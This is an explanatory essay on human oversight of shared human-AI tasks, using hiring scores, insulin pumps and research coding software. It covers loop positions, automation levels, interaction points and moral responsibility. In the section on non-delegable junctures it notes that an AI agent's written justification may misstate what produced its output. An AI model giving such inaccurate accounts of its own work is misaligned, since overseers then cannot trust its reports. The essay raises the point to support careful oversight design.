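# Where people can keep oversight and responsibility in tasks shared with AI systems

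## What is a shared human-AI task, and what does it mean to oversee one?

In a shared task, a person and an AI system each do part of the information processing that leads to one action. Human oversight of such a task means monitoring the AI system and intervening when needed, to reduce harm. Doctors, loan officers, police officers and welfare advisers now work this way. Whether they still control the decisions they sign for is a question for psychology and philosophy as much as for engineering.

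Recruitment is an everyday example. A recruiter has a post to fill and several hundred applicants, each of whom has recorded a video answering the same interview questions. One program transcribes the answers, and a second uses the transcripts to score each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 percent. The recruiter gets a list ranked by score, invites the top eight applicants to an interview, and rejects the rest.

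The invitations are the recruiter's own action, because she chose the names and could have chosen others. But she did not watch the videos, and she had no part in deciding what counts as a good answer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hiring system with nearly the same design, whose developers trained the evaluation program on 1,000 earlier applicants. A known weakness of that system is that poor audio causes transcription errors, which can lower an applicant's score. The errors are worse when the applicant's first language is not English. So the applicant in place 140 may be there because of a cheap microphone, and the recruiter cannot tell this from the list.

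Any recommendation depends on choices of this sort, about which data are relevant and what to infer from them. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, names recruitment as one field where such choices influence the person who decides. It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for arrangements in which a person makes the final decision under the influence of a system's recommendation. The EDPS does not class every recommender as an automated decision-maker, but it advises organisations to presume automation where people rely heavily on recommendations, and to oversee the system as if it ran alone.

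### Where the question comes from

In 2024, Calero Valdez, Heine and four other human-computer interaction researchers at the University of Lübeck wrote about the EU's AI Act in *The European commitment to human-centered technology*. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including hiring tools. The researchers objected that it relies on terms such as oversight and transparency while the theory of how people interact with AI is still unfinished. They then asked, more generally, when people's control over an action becomes so remote that they can no longer take responsibility for it, or no longer should. They also asked at which interaction points in a shared task better awareness of the machine's processing could establish oversight.

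"Can no longer" and "should no longer" are separate questions. The recruiter's ability to take responsibility depends on what she can know and do. Whether she should take it is partly a question of fairness, because it may be wrong to hold her to her signature even if her firm can make her sign for every refusal.

An interaction point is a place in a shared task where the person can see, add, change, approve, stop or undo something. The obvious one for the recruiter is when she picks names from the list. Depending on the software, she may also be able to open a video, correct a transcript or hold back the refusals for a day. These points fall at different stages of the process: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out.

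The Lübeck group calls this awareness "information processing awareness", meaning that a person can perceive, understand and predict how a system processes information. A recruiter who has it notices that the score is based on a transcript, understands why a noisy recording lowers the score, and expects the next applicant with a bad connection to be scored too low. Calero Valdez and colleagues postulate that people's ability to oversee a system depends on this awareness. That link needs testing, because someone could understand the scoring well and still approve the list without checking it on a busy afternoon.

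They propose starting from the way people control their own actions and treating AI as a gradual change to that control. Thirty years ago, the recruiter would have read a pile of letters, compared them with what the post required, picked some and written back. One can then add the machine piece by piece: first a keyword filter, then transcripts, scores, a ranking, and perhaps finally automatic refusals. After each addition, one can ask what she still perceives, what she still decides, and whether she could still correct a mistake. Someone who starts instead from the finished AI system and looks for a place to put a person will probably add an approval button at the end of the process.

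Schrills and Franke of the Lübeck group similarly warn against reducing the "human-in-the-loop" to a static checkpoint in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026). They defend the gradual view by arguing that AI continues earlier automation. For example, if a neural network runs a home's heating, the people living there may lose track of when and why the heater comes on. Researchers already knew this difficulty from simpler automatic systems, and the network's opacity makes it worse without changing its structure.

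How far this continuity holds depends partly on how automation is defined. Calero Valdez and colleagues use the term narrowly, for a machine's performance of a task that people performed before. The textbook chapter *Automation* quotes a wider definition, in which a machine partially or fully does something a person did or "conceivably could" do. The wider definition suits AI better. Probably no firm ever paid someone to grade several hundred filmed interviews based on the pattern of 1,000 earlier ones, so there may be no former human practice to start from, but one can still ask what a person would need to know to do it well.

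Schrills and Franke themselves point out a second limit on the continuity. Engineers wrote the rules of older automatic systems for well-specified tasks, whereas current AI systems derive their processing from data. The recruiter who wants to know why an answer scored 40 cannot look up the rule, because nobody wrote one.

### Monitoring and intervening

Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate human activity in which one or more people monitor the operation and output of an AI system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. The word "deliberate" excludes a colleague who happens to spot an odd result. An organisation has to appoint an overseer and train that person to monitor the system and intervene.

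An overseer needs to be able to both monitor and intervene. A recruiter who can see that a transcript is gibberish but cannot change the list of applicants has no way to act on what she sees. If she can reorder the list but sees only names and numbers, she has no basis for moving one applicant above another. In the hiring case of Gaube and colleagues, the overseer can do both. A tool warns her of poor audio and high transcription error rates, and she may ignore the score and assess the applicant herself.

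She is also the user of the same system. As a user she wants to know whom to invite, and as an overseer she has to judge whether the score is fit to use for this particular applicant. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate a task layer, where people and software do the work, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that work, and they allow one person to have a role in both. Other overseers can work at a greater distance from the task. In their case a technician monitors the scores of whole groups of applicants for drift and unfairness, and compliance officers judge whether a reported problem amounts to discrimination. Either can stop the evaluation program altogether, which the recruiter cannot do on her own. Having more overseers does not guarantee more oversight, though. When the researchers wrote down who was to do what, they found a risk that two formally designated overseers would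 each leave responsibility to the other.

Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. The least demanding level is for a person to take over when the AI system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. It is harder to detect errors in output that looks normal, and harder still to correct the wrong outputs while leaving the right ones alone, well enough that the person and the system together do better than either would alone. A recruiter who discards every third score on a hunch intervenes often but may make the selection worse.

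The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) also describes oversight as supervising a system, assessing its outputs and, where necessary, overriding, suspending or disregarding them. It adds that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm is badly designed and should not go into use until its makers have dealt with the risks. On that view, a recruiter who has to correct half the list every week has reason to withdraw the software.

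### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe the overseer's position in relation to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, acts, and takes in the results. A widely used version comes from the debate about weapons, where Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) calls a human "in the loop" if a robot can select targets and deliver force only on a human command, "on the loop" if the robot can do so under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and "out of the loop" if it acts without human input or interaction.

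These terms also apply to hiring. If the recruiter is in the loop, she must approve each invitation or refusal before it goes out. If she is on the loop, the software sends them itself while she watches and can stop it. If she is out of the loop, the software sends them without her supervision, and she learns who was invited only when the candidates arrive for their interviews.

These labels describe formal powers, which can exist without meaningful oversight. Human Rights Watch (2013) counted some weapons that technically have a human on the loop as fully autonomous, because supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. Oversight can be just as limited when a human is in the loop. For example, a recruiter who approves three hundred refusals in ten minutes is formally in the loop but spends an average of two seconds on each applicant.

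People who have only been watching a process have difficulty detecting its failures and taking over when it fails. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. They lose track of the process's current state, and over time they lose the skill of running it.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why this difficulty arises where it does the most harm. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that may include the hardest ones. The operator has to step in when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual, but automation has removed the routine work through which operators gained and kept that skill. Bainbridge also thought it impossible for operators to monitor a computer that was installed because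 it makes better decisions than they do, since they have no sound basis for judging those decisions.

The argument about knowledge also applies to a recruiter, although she has no process to stabilise within seconds and can leave a doubtful file until tomorrow. The obvious matches hardly need her, so her judgment matters most for cases such as an unusual career or a garbled recording. She judges these cases without having read the several hundred ordinary applications that would once have given her a sense of the field of applicants.

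Automation bias is a different failing, in which a person follows a machine's output, or misses what the machine missed, without checking adequately. It can affect someone who is fully involved in the task. The recruiter shows it if she rejects an applicant because of a low score despite having their excellent CV open in front of her, or if she overlooks a missing licence because the software didn't flag it.

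### Four kinds of responsibility

Suppose the applicant ranked 140th was the best candidate, missed the interview because of the noisy recording, and complains. Who is responsible? Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, separate four senses of "responsible", drawing on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military teams of people and AI, phrases the same four as questions: whose duty was it to do something about this, what made it happen, who is answerable for it, and who is liable?

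Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. For the recruiter, these include evaluating applicants and keeping the process within discrimination law. Software can have tasks, but Porter and colleagues argue that it cannot have moral or legal duties, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act differently. They would judge a role by whether it is clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. The manager's role in Gaube and colleagues' hiring case seems doubtful on the last criterion, because the manager must fill the post quickly and also judge whether each applicant's score is fit to use.

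Causal responsibility concerns who or what produced the outcome. Porter and colleagues require only that an actor be *a* cause, meaning a necessary element in some set of conditions that together sufficed for the result. The transcription program meets this definition, and so does the recruiter, because this refusal would not have gone out without her click. Causal responsibility can also be a matter of degree, based on how much a person's own contribution helped produce the outcome. If the recruiter would have sent out whatever list the software gave her, she is still a cause of the refusal, but she had almost no share in deciding who received one.

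A person is morally responsible for something when it is fitting to praise them, blame them or demand reasons from them. This kind of responsibility has stricter conditions. According to Porter and colleagues, the recruiter must have been a cause of the refusal, been able in practice to choose otherwise, and been in a position to foresee the consequences. To be blamed, she must also have fallen short of a duty or of ordinary care for others. If she dismissed a warning about the audio, she plausibly meets all these conditions. If nobody told her that sound affects the score, the answer depends on what she could reasonably have foreseen, and people will disagree. One might argue that anyone who rejects applicants by a number ought to ask where it comes from, but also that her employer, which bought the software and trained her on it, owed her that information.

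Legal responsibility, or liability, means that someone can be punished or ordered to pay compensation. It can fall on someone other than the person who acted. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for a wrong its employee committed, and *What's my role?* (2024) notes that this can hold even if the employer did not help cause the wrong.

The four kinds can therefore fall on different people, and role responsibility is the easiest to assign. A firm can name the recruiter as overseer of the list in one line of her job description without giving her access to the videos or time to watch them. If she then takes the blame for the lost candidate, she becomes what researchers call a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest to the accident who absorbs the blame for a failure of the wider system. Moral responsibility requires control and knowledge, which her job description does not give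 her, so the question that Calero Valdez and colleagues ask about lost control bears most directly on this kind of responsibility.

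## At which points in a shared task can a person step in?

A person can step into a shared task at any of its four stages, before the work starts, or after it ends, if the design allows it. Most designs allow it at only a few of these points. For example, a recruiter who can reorder the list of candidates may be unable to correct a transcript, and a firm that can retrain its scoring program probably can't do so before this week's rejections go out.

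### Stages and levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out the four stages to give designers an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. Each stage (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, carrying it out) can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can differ between stages of the same system. In the hiring system, software transcribes and scores the videos with almost no human help, so the first two stages are highly automated. The recruiter picks names from a ranking, so selection is partly automated. If she writes the emails herself, the last stage is manual.

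*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, ranked the ways of dividing a decision between operator and computer on a ten-level scale. In the widely used later version, the computer gives no help at level 1. It lists all the options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. From level 7 upwards the computer acts by itself. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only at its own discretion at level 9. At level 10 the person has no part in the decision.

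This scale lists few points at which a person can step in. A person can choose, approve or veto, but the scale has no step for correcting a transcript or changing what counts as a good answer. Parasuraman and colleagues applied levels of automation to all four stages, which can include this kind of work, because a low level in acquisition or analysis means that a person supplies or interprets some of the information.

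Researchers later combined stage and level into a single measure, the degree of automation, which rises as automation reaches later stages and as the machine gains authority within a stage. Kaber, another automation researcher, doubted that stages and levels help in designing systems. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simpler and more elaborate versions of the model could address some of these doubts.

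### What the levels leave out

Schrills and Franke object that the stage model specifies what the machine should do and largely defines the person's role as whatever is left. This is a little unfair to Parasuraman and colleagues, whose main criterion for choosing a level was its consequences for human performance. But the levels don't capture how easily a person can check the machine's work. Two hiring systems could have identical levels at all four stages, yet one could let the recruiter open an applicant's video with a click while the other made her request it from an archive. She would catch far more transcription errors with the first.

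Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that more automation need not mean less human control, and he plots the two on separate axes. Airbags and pacemakers are highly automated and give people little control, because nobody has time to intervene. Piano playing and cycling involve little automation and a lot of human control, which is how people want them. Mousetraps and land mines have little of either. For complex tasks in varying conditions, he wants designers to aim for high levels of both, as in surgical robots that let a surgeon make finer incisions in hard-to-reach places.

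Too much automation and too much human control can both kill. Boeing's designers gave the 737 MAX an automatic flight control system that depended on a single sensor. They believed the system could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and pilots received no training in overriding it. To guard against too much human control, aircraft have interlocks that let pilots engage reverse thrust only once a gauge in the landing gear registers that the plane is on the ground.

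How independent the two axes are depends on what a person controls. Someone using an automatic camera gives up control of the exposure but still chooses where to point it, when to press the button and which pictures to delete. A single score for "human control" doesn't show that control is high at some points and absent at others. Similarly, a driver can't control the airbag during a crash, but engineers can test the design beforehand and monitor it across thousands of cars, as Shneiderman says they must.

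He also rejects the view, which he attributes to Johnson and colleagues (2014), that computers can be teammates or "co-active partners". He sees them as tools that support human activity. Schrills and Franke don't need to settle this, because their model describes person and machine in the same terms but keeps their contributions separate.

### The Integrated Information Processing model

The model starts from the control loop, which engineers use to describe thermostats and psychologists use to describe human action. An agent compares the situation it perceives with the one it aims for, acts to reduce the difference, then perceives the result and compares again. A technician minding an industrial oven reads the thermometer, compares the reading with a target temperature and opens a vent if the oven is too hot. An automatic controller does the same with a sensor, a set point and a fan. In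 a shared task, the person and the machine run one such loop together, and it has three functions.

The input function produces a picture of the current situation. The machine contributes data, such as sensor readings and database records. The person contributes information, which here means something they have already interpreted, since people cannot pass on raw sensations. In emergency care, for example, an algorithm may predict from health records what resources a patient will need, while the nurse knows that the patient will need more because they do not speak the local language. Schrills and Franke call the input *adequate* when the person and machine together have enough information for the task and it is sufficiently correct.

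The reference function holds the goals and methods against which the agents judge the situation. For the machine this is the algorithm, whether written by engineers or learned from data, and for the person it is a "cognitive frame" of priorities, expectations and procedures. The aim is *reference consonance*, meaning that the goals and methods of one side do not contradict those of the other. They need not be identical. A driver may plan by arrival time while the navigation system uses trip duration, without any conflict. But if a forum manager wants to encourage newcomers and the moderation software favours terse, punitive replies, the two work against each other. The difference in form between an algorithm and a cognitive frame can also cause trouble, because a person who cannot interpret the algorithm cannot tell whether it contradicts their aims.

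The output function covers what each side does about the gap between the actual and the desired situation, including making choices. *Output operativity* exists when both can act in a way that benefits the task. A home energy system that displays "High tariff now" is correct but not very useful. If it proposes running the dishwasher at 22:00 to save an estimated €0.34, the resident can act on it. A person's action can also fail to benefit the task, for example when they order a temperature change in a room with no connected heater. *Integrating Humans and Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Tasks* (Schrills, 2025), a dissertation that contains an earlier version of the model, called this third quality "output diagnosticity". The newer term is broader because it also covers whether anyone can carry out the next step.

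The large loop contains smaller ones in which people repair a shortfall. Each agent has a preferred level of each quality. When people sense that the actual level is lower, they add or request something, adjust the settings or their own stance, and check again. Because an AI assistant has no access to the rest of their project, programmers repair the input by running tests and rewriting its suggestions. Pathologists searching for comparable tissue images repair the reference by adjusting which visual features count as similar.

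These inner loops matter most for oversight, but they start only when someone notices a shortfall. Schrills and Franke distinguish between the information that is present and what the agents judge to be missing. The recruiter with several hundred neat scores may feel that she has everything she needs, but if nothing on her screen mentions audio quality, she is wrong and no correction begins. She might also notice the problem and accept it, because on a busy day her preferred level is low.

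Schrills and Franke offer the model as a framework and design aid, and say it is not a fully validated predictive theory. Nobody has yet shown that the three qualities are independent, that they predict behaviour better than established concepts such as trust, or that they can be measured reliably. Other researchers conducted the studies of programmers and pathologists, and interpreting those studies in the model's terms illustrates the model but does not test it. For now, designers can use it to diagnose why a person who nominally has control still cannot correct anything, by checking each of the three qualities.

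### Automated insulin delivery, step by step

People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin to keep their blood glucose within a safe range. An automated delivery system connects a glucose sensor on the body to an insulin pump through an algorithm that calculates the dose. Schrills describes current systems as "hybrid closed loops", which regulate glucose largely by themselves but still depend on the user for some information or decisions.

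For input, the machine has the sensor readings and a record of the insulin still active in the body. The user knows what they are eating and has to report the carbohydrates in time. Some systems also require reports of physical activity, and others have dropped that requirement.

The reference function contains the user's therapy goals, such as a target glucose level. It also contains values the algorithm has learned about the user, especially insulin sensitivity, which is how strongly a given dose lowers their glucose. In systems that do not learn, users adjust such values by hand. A self-learning system does this for them, but it may be harder to predict, and users may be unsure whether they can still change the goals.

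At the output, some systems suggest a single dose and leave the decision to the user, which is level 4 on the ten-level scale. Others, which Schrills places at level 8, deliver the insulin automatically, and the user can intervene but does not always learn of the dose. When glucose falls too low, the user has to eat something because current systems cannot supply sugar.

The system repeats this cycle every five minutes, or 288 times a day, whereas someone who tests with a finger prick may check four times. Nobody could approve 288 decisions a day, especially since some happen during sleep, so an approval button at each dose would give users very little control. They control the system mostly through the goals they set and the facts they report.

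Timing also limits when a person can step in. Suppose a user eats a large plate of pasta at seven and forgets to report it. The sensor detects the rise in glucose only once it is under way, and insulin takes time to act, so a correction at nine comes two hours after the meal. Or suppose the user reports the pasta and the pump delivers the insulin, but a phone call then keeps the user from eating. Nobody can remove the insulin. The system can hold back further doses, but the user has to eat something to offset the first one.

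### When one side holds facts the other needs

The plate of pasta is an example of informational interdependence, in which one side of a shared task holds facts the other needs to do its part. The dependence is mutual. A user who sees a high glucose reading but not how much insulin is still active may take an extra dose by hand, causing their glucose to fall dangerously low. Schrills has studied the same interdependence among people learning ultrasound diagnosis.

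Sometimes a person knows a relevant fact but can't enter it into the system. Contact-tracing apps during the COVID-19 pandemic commonly calculated the risk of an encounter from Bluetooth signal strength, the length of the contact and an assumption about infectiousness, without accounting for masks or ventilation. Schrills and Franke recount that people considered these factors themselves, and interviews with users of Canada's COVID Alert app found them doing so when they interpreted their notifications. A user could decide that a warning mattered less because everyone had been outdoors, but this changed only the user's response and not the risk score.

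A task may depend on a person who knows facts the machine lacks, but knowing them does not put that person in charge. Someone who enters carbohydrates into an insulin dosing system at every meal is partly supplying data, much as a sensor does. Such knowledge can still support oversight, because it gives the person independent grounds for doubting a result. For example, a diabetic who has just finished a long run has a reason to question a large insulin dose.

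### Eight interaction points

In a typical shared task, a person can intervene in eight ways, which differ in what they can see, what they can change and how late in the task they can act.

| Interaction point | What the person can see | What the person can change | How late it comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting goals and limits | The task and past results, but not the cases to come | What the system aims for and what it may never do, such as a target glucose level or a maximum dose | Before the work starts |
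| Supplying facts only the person has | The data the system holds, if the interface lists them | The information behind the result, such as an unreported meal or a garbled transcript | During acquisition; a later fact needs a new calculation |
| Correcting criteria | The reasons or weights behind a result, if the interface gives them | How the system weighs evidence, such as whether a gap in a CV counts against an applicant | During analysis, though often only after bad results have exposed the problem |
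| Choosing among options | The options the system kept, rarely those it discarded | Which action follows | After analysis, before the action |
| Approving or vetoing | One proposed action, perhaps with a reason | Whether that action goes ahead | Just before the action, sometimes against a deadline |
| Stopping | An action in progress and any warnings | What has not happened yet | During the action |
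| Undoing | The action and its first effects | Only those effects that are reversible | After the action |
| Reviewing afterwards | The outcome and whatever records exist | Goals, criteria and data for later cases, and redress for this one | After any harm |

The further down the table a point is, the more people generally know about the particular case and the less they can do about it. Someone who sets a limit in advance affects every later case without knowing any of them. A reviewer may know exactly what went wrong for the applicant in place 140, but that applicant's interview slot went to someone else weeks ago. A system is therefore hard to oversee if people can step in only at one end of the task, even if they have ample opportunity to do so there.

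Schrills and Franke suggest interface features for several of these points. A summary of the values the system has recognised, with a button for adding a missing one, lets people supply facts. A slider for weighing cost against quality, next to a link that explains the result, lets them correct criteria. For choices, they suggest two to four clearly different options, each with a preview and an instant undo. Instant undo works when a writing assistant has inserted a paragraph. An insulin dose, or a refusal that an applicant has already read, can't be undone, so the designer has to let people step in earlier.

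*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) analyses two accidents in which a person could step in, but the opportunity was almost useless. In one, in March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian crossing the road, although an operator was supposed to watch and take over if necessary. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying her, and first warned the operator with 0.2 seconds left, which is roughly a human reaction time. The operator had been looking down for the last six seconds and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the collision. Someone watching the road might have acted sooner, but the warning came too late to help anyone relying on it.

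People had much more time to act when Notre-Dame cathedral caught fire in April 2019. The alarm system, which used no AI, displayed a short message that did not give the fire's exact location. An employee on his third day in the job sent a guard to check the attic, a six-minute climb, but the guard went up into the neighbouring building by mistake. More than half an hour passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade. In the terms of the loop, the alarm's output had low operativity because the people who received it could not turn it into the right action, even though it was correct.

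### How much a person's answer can change

Chiodo and colleagues also describe human-in-the-loop set-ups formally, using the "oracle machine" from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what machines can compute. An oracle machine runs its program but can pause to query an outside source, then continue with the reply. Here the outside source is a person, and an unrequested intervention also counts as a query. A query is *real* only if the computation can branch at that point and at least two different outputs are still possible, not counting the option to halt the machine.

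When a person can step in depends on which of three set-ups is used, as a route planner can illustrate. In *trivial monitoring*, the person answers no real questions. The driver enters a start and a destination, gets one route and can take it or leave it. Mathematically, the machine computes a total function, with a fixed output for every input, and the person can only prevent it from finishing. In *endpoint action*, the person answers exactly one real question, and the answer is the output. The planner offers the fastest, the most economical and the most reliable route, and the driver picks one. This corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which the machine converts the whole problem into a single question. In *involved interaction*, the machine can ask any number of real questions, each depending on earlier answers. This corresponds to a Turing reduction. The driver types "I want to visit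 my sibling", and after some questions about dates and luggage the planner may suggest the train, or another weekend.

The number of questions alone does not determine which set-up a system has. If a planner always asks the same 20 yes-or-no questions, a designer could in theory replace them with a single choice at the end among all combinations of answers. The computation would be essentially equivalent, but the driver would have to choose from 1,048,576 (2<sup>20</sup>) options. Chiodo and colleagues use this case to show that a purely computational description leaves out human limits.

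Approving, vetoing and stopping a single proposal all count as trivial monitoring in the taxonomy of eight interaction points. Choosing among options is endpoint action. Supplying facts and correcting criteria can produce involved interaction if the machine recalculates and the exchange continues. "Trivial" here describes the effect on the computation, and a person who can only press stop may still save a life. The taxonomy also barely covers goals and limits set in advance. The driver chooses the destination even under trivial monitoring, and most people would consider that the most important decision of the trip.

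The taxonomy is good at exposing set-ups in which people seem more involved than they are. If a recruiter could pick any name but always takes the top eight, one more line of code could do the same. Chiodo and colleagues see this pattern in the SCHUFA case, on which the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2023. A lender seemed to make the final decision on credit, but it relied heavily on an agency's score and looked at no other relevant data, so the apparent endpoint action was really trivial monitoring. Such cases are hard to detect from outside. An auditor can easily confirm that a system asks for a person's input, but showing that the input affects the result is much harder, and a developer could request a careful judgment and then ignore it.

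Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it gives people more chances to contribute what they know and to notice errors before the final output. They add that each set-up tends to fail differently. People who can only stop a process may get tired or lack the courage to stop it. With endpoint action, the result depends on a single judgment, which a confusing display can ruin. With involved interaction, many small exchanges that hardly alter the result can hide superficial engagement. The person's contribution is also harder to trace, since each answer changes the machine's next question and each question changes how the person sees the problem. Chiodo and colleagues consider it unavoidable that the more a person can influence the process, the harder it is to tell afterwards which part of the result was theirs.

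### Points that people should not delegate

People may not use the chance to step in, because monitoring a reliable machine is dull and they stop doing it well. Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, respond by building certain human decisions into the procedure, so that the work cannot continue without them. They call these points "non-delegable junctures". A step is non-delegable, regardless of how capable the machine is, if people set the criteria for doing it well and handing it to a machine would make it fail those criteria.

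Lehle and Kaesmayr use the example of qualitative content analysis, a method for sorting texts such as interview transcripts into categories by documented rules. They find three points where a person steps in. First, a researcher who knows the field has to decide which concepts are relevant to the study. Second, researchers have to accept, change or reject each proposed category, because a good category is one they can defend by argument. Third, before anyone applies the finished categories, people have to discuss them with the interviewees, colleagues or others in the field. Lehle and Kaesmayr think an AI agent cannot do this last step because it does not belong to the community whose agreement is sought.

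The software enforces each point where a person steps in. No agent can consult the store of concepts until a human author has stamped it with a version. One agent proposes categories during development. A second agent, which has no access to the first one's working context, applies them to the texts, and it cannot start until the human discussion is on record. Both agents can read the rules and concepts but cannot change them. Every step leaves a record of who or what performed it, so a reader can trace the coding of a sentence back to the human decisions that allowed it.

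These records keep human and machine contributions apart, which reduces but does not remove the tracing problem that Chiodo and colleagues describe. A log can show that a researcher approved a category, but not whether she would have thought of it without the agent's proposal. Lehle and Kaesmayr warn that an agent's written justification may misstate what produced its output, so none of the three junctures relies on one.

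They argue that the checkpoints work without depending on anyone's vigilance. This claim is central to the design and needs an empirical test, but they present none. The software can guarantee that a researcher makes an entry before the next step begins, but not that the researcher has thought the decision through. A tired researcher can accept forty categories in a minute, and the log will look the same as it would after a day of argument.

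Whether the idea carries over to other tasks depends on who sets the standard for each step. Lehle and Kaesmayr claim their three junctures only for content analysis, and expect people in other fields to work out their own. In hiring, deciding what the post requires seems like a good point for a person to step in, since "suitable" means whatever the firm can defend as suitable. Transcribing the videos does not, because a transcript can be checked against the recording. In insulin delivery, a machine can take over calculating the dose, because the body's response shows whether a dose was right for a given target. But how to weigh tighter glucose control against the risk of dangerous lows depends partly on what the patient is willing to live with, which a sensor can't measure.

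## What must a person know and control to be responsible for the result?

A person who had a chance to step in is morally responsible for the result only if they also had control and knowledge, as the case of the lost candidate showed. Philosophers usually state these as two conditions. The control condition is that the person could choose among real alternatives and carry out the choice. A passenger who sees the driver fall asleep but cannot reach the wheel does not meet this condition. The knowledge condition, or epistemic condition, is that the person knew, or could have known, enough to see what the choice would lead to. A waiter who unknowingly serves a cup that someone else has poisoned does not meet it.

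Automated processing can leave a person without the knowledge or the control that responsibility requires. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars. A radio signal takes 20 minutes to arrive, so if the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, the technician had too little control to be responsible for the loss. The recruiter lacked knowledge, since she could not look up why an answer scored 40. Matthias explains that what a neural network has learned is spread over numerical weights that nobody can read directly. Researchers have since learned to interpret parts of such networks, but this hardly helps her while she has a list to finish.

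### The responsibility gap

Matthias begins with the way people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. The maker's manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it as described accepts responsibility for the consequences. If someone burns their house down with a candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement:

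1. People can justly hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person has enough control over it, and control requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. Programmers used to write every rule a machine followed. A learning machine changes its own rules while it runs, in response to surroundings its makers never saw.
3. Such a machine learns by trial and error, so its makers cannot remove all errors beforehand.
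4. Often nobody can supervise it either, because it has information the person lacks, works too fast, juggles too many variables, or would cost too much to watch.
5. For a growing class of machine actions, therefore, neither the maker nor the operator has enough control, and nobody can justly hold either of them responsible.

He adds that people will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot handle tasks such as traffic control or planetary exploration. In one of his examples, an elevator that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which causes considerable financial damage. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but could not have predicted this wait.

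The argument depends on what "predict" means in the first premise. The manufacturer could not foresee this particular wait, but could easily foresee that a learning elevator would sometimes strand somebody. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge because knowing that 97 percent of elevators run close to their optimum does not rule out errors. That dismissal seems hasty. A doctor who prescribes a drug with a known side effect cannot tell which patient will suffer it, but she chose to accept the risk and can be asked to defend that choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give a case of pure chance. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows the result is random, and has to accept that others will hold them accountable for it.

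Another of Matthias's examples counts against him. A program diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that have no senior pathologist, and its programmer has made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly hold the programmer responsible for a false alarm if the program's limits were clearly known beforehand. But the programmer chose the balance between the two errors with full control and a good understanding of the consequences. A healthy patient who spent a month believing she had cancer can reasonably ask why he chose that balance. If he has an excellent answer, he is responsible for the choice but not to blame for it.

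The gap is therefore narrower than Matthias suggests. It is narrower still for programs whose makers stop training them before release, because testers can examine a version that will not keep changing. The remaining failures are those of a kind nobody could have foreseen and those someone could have foreseen if the relevant knowledge had reached them.

### Too little responsibility or too much?

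Some philosophers doubt that AI creates a new problem here. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace the problem to how people think about responsibility, not to advanced technology. *Uncovering the gap* reduces the supposedly new problem to one of two older ones. One is the problem of "many hands", where so many people contribute to a harm that no single contribution seems enough for blame. The other is whether a group, such as a company, can itself be responsible. These replies may well be right about the philosophy, but an applicant who lost a job because of a bad microphone still needs to know whom to ask.

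Kiener (2025) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that there are usually too many people who could be asked to answer for a harm. He uses a less demanding kind of responsibility, which he calls strict moral answerability. A person is answerable for a harm if they caused or helped cause it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. They need not have done anything wrong. His model is the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an explanation, even if he can say little more than that he took care and could not have prevented it.

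In one of Kiener's AI cases, Carol has designed software that speeds a car up when its sensors report a clear road, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly when wet. One foggy day the software accelerates, the tyres slip and the car crashes. Neither factor would have caused the crash alone, and both Carol and Dan had a duty to guard against crashes, so Kiener holds each of them answerable for the whole crash. A smaller causal contribution may weaken a person's duty to answer but does not cancel it. A real case would also involve testers, regulators, interface designers and safety consultants. Calling all of them to account would be impractical, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

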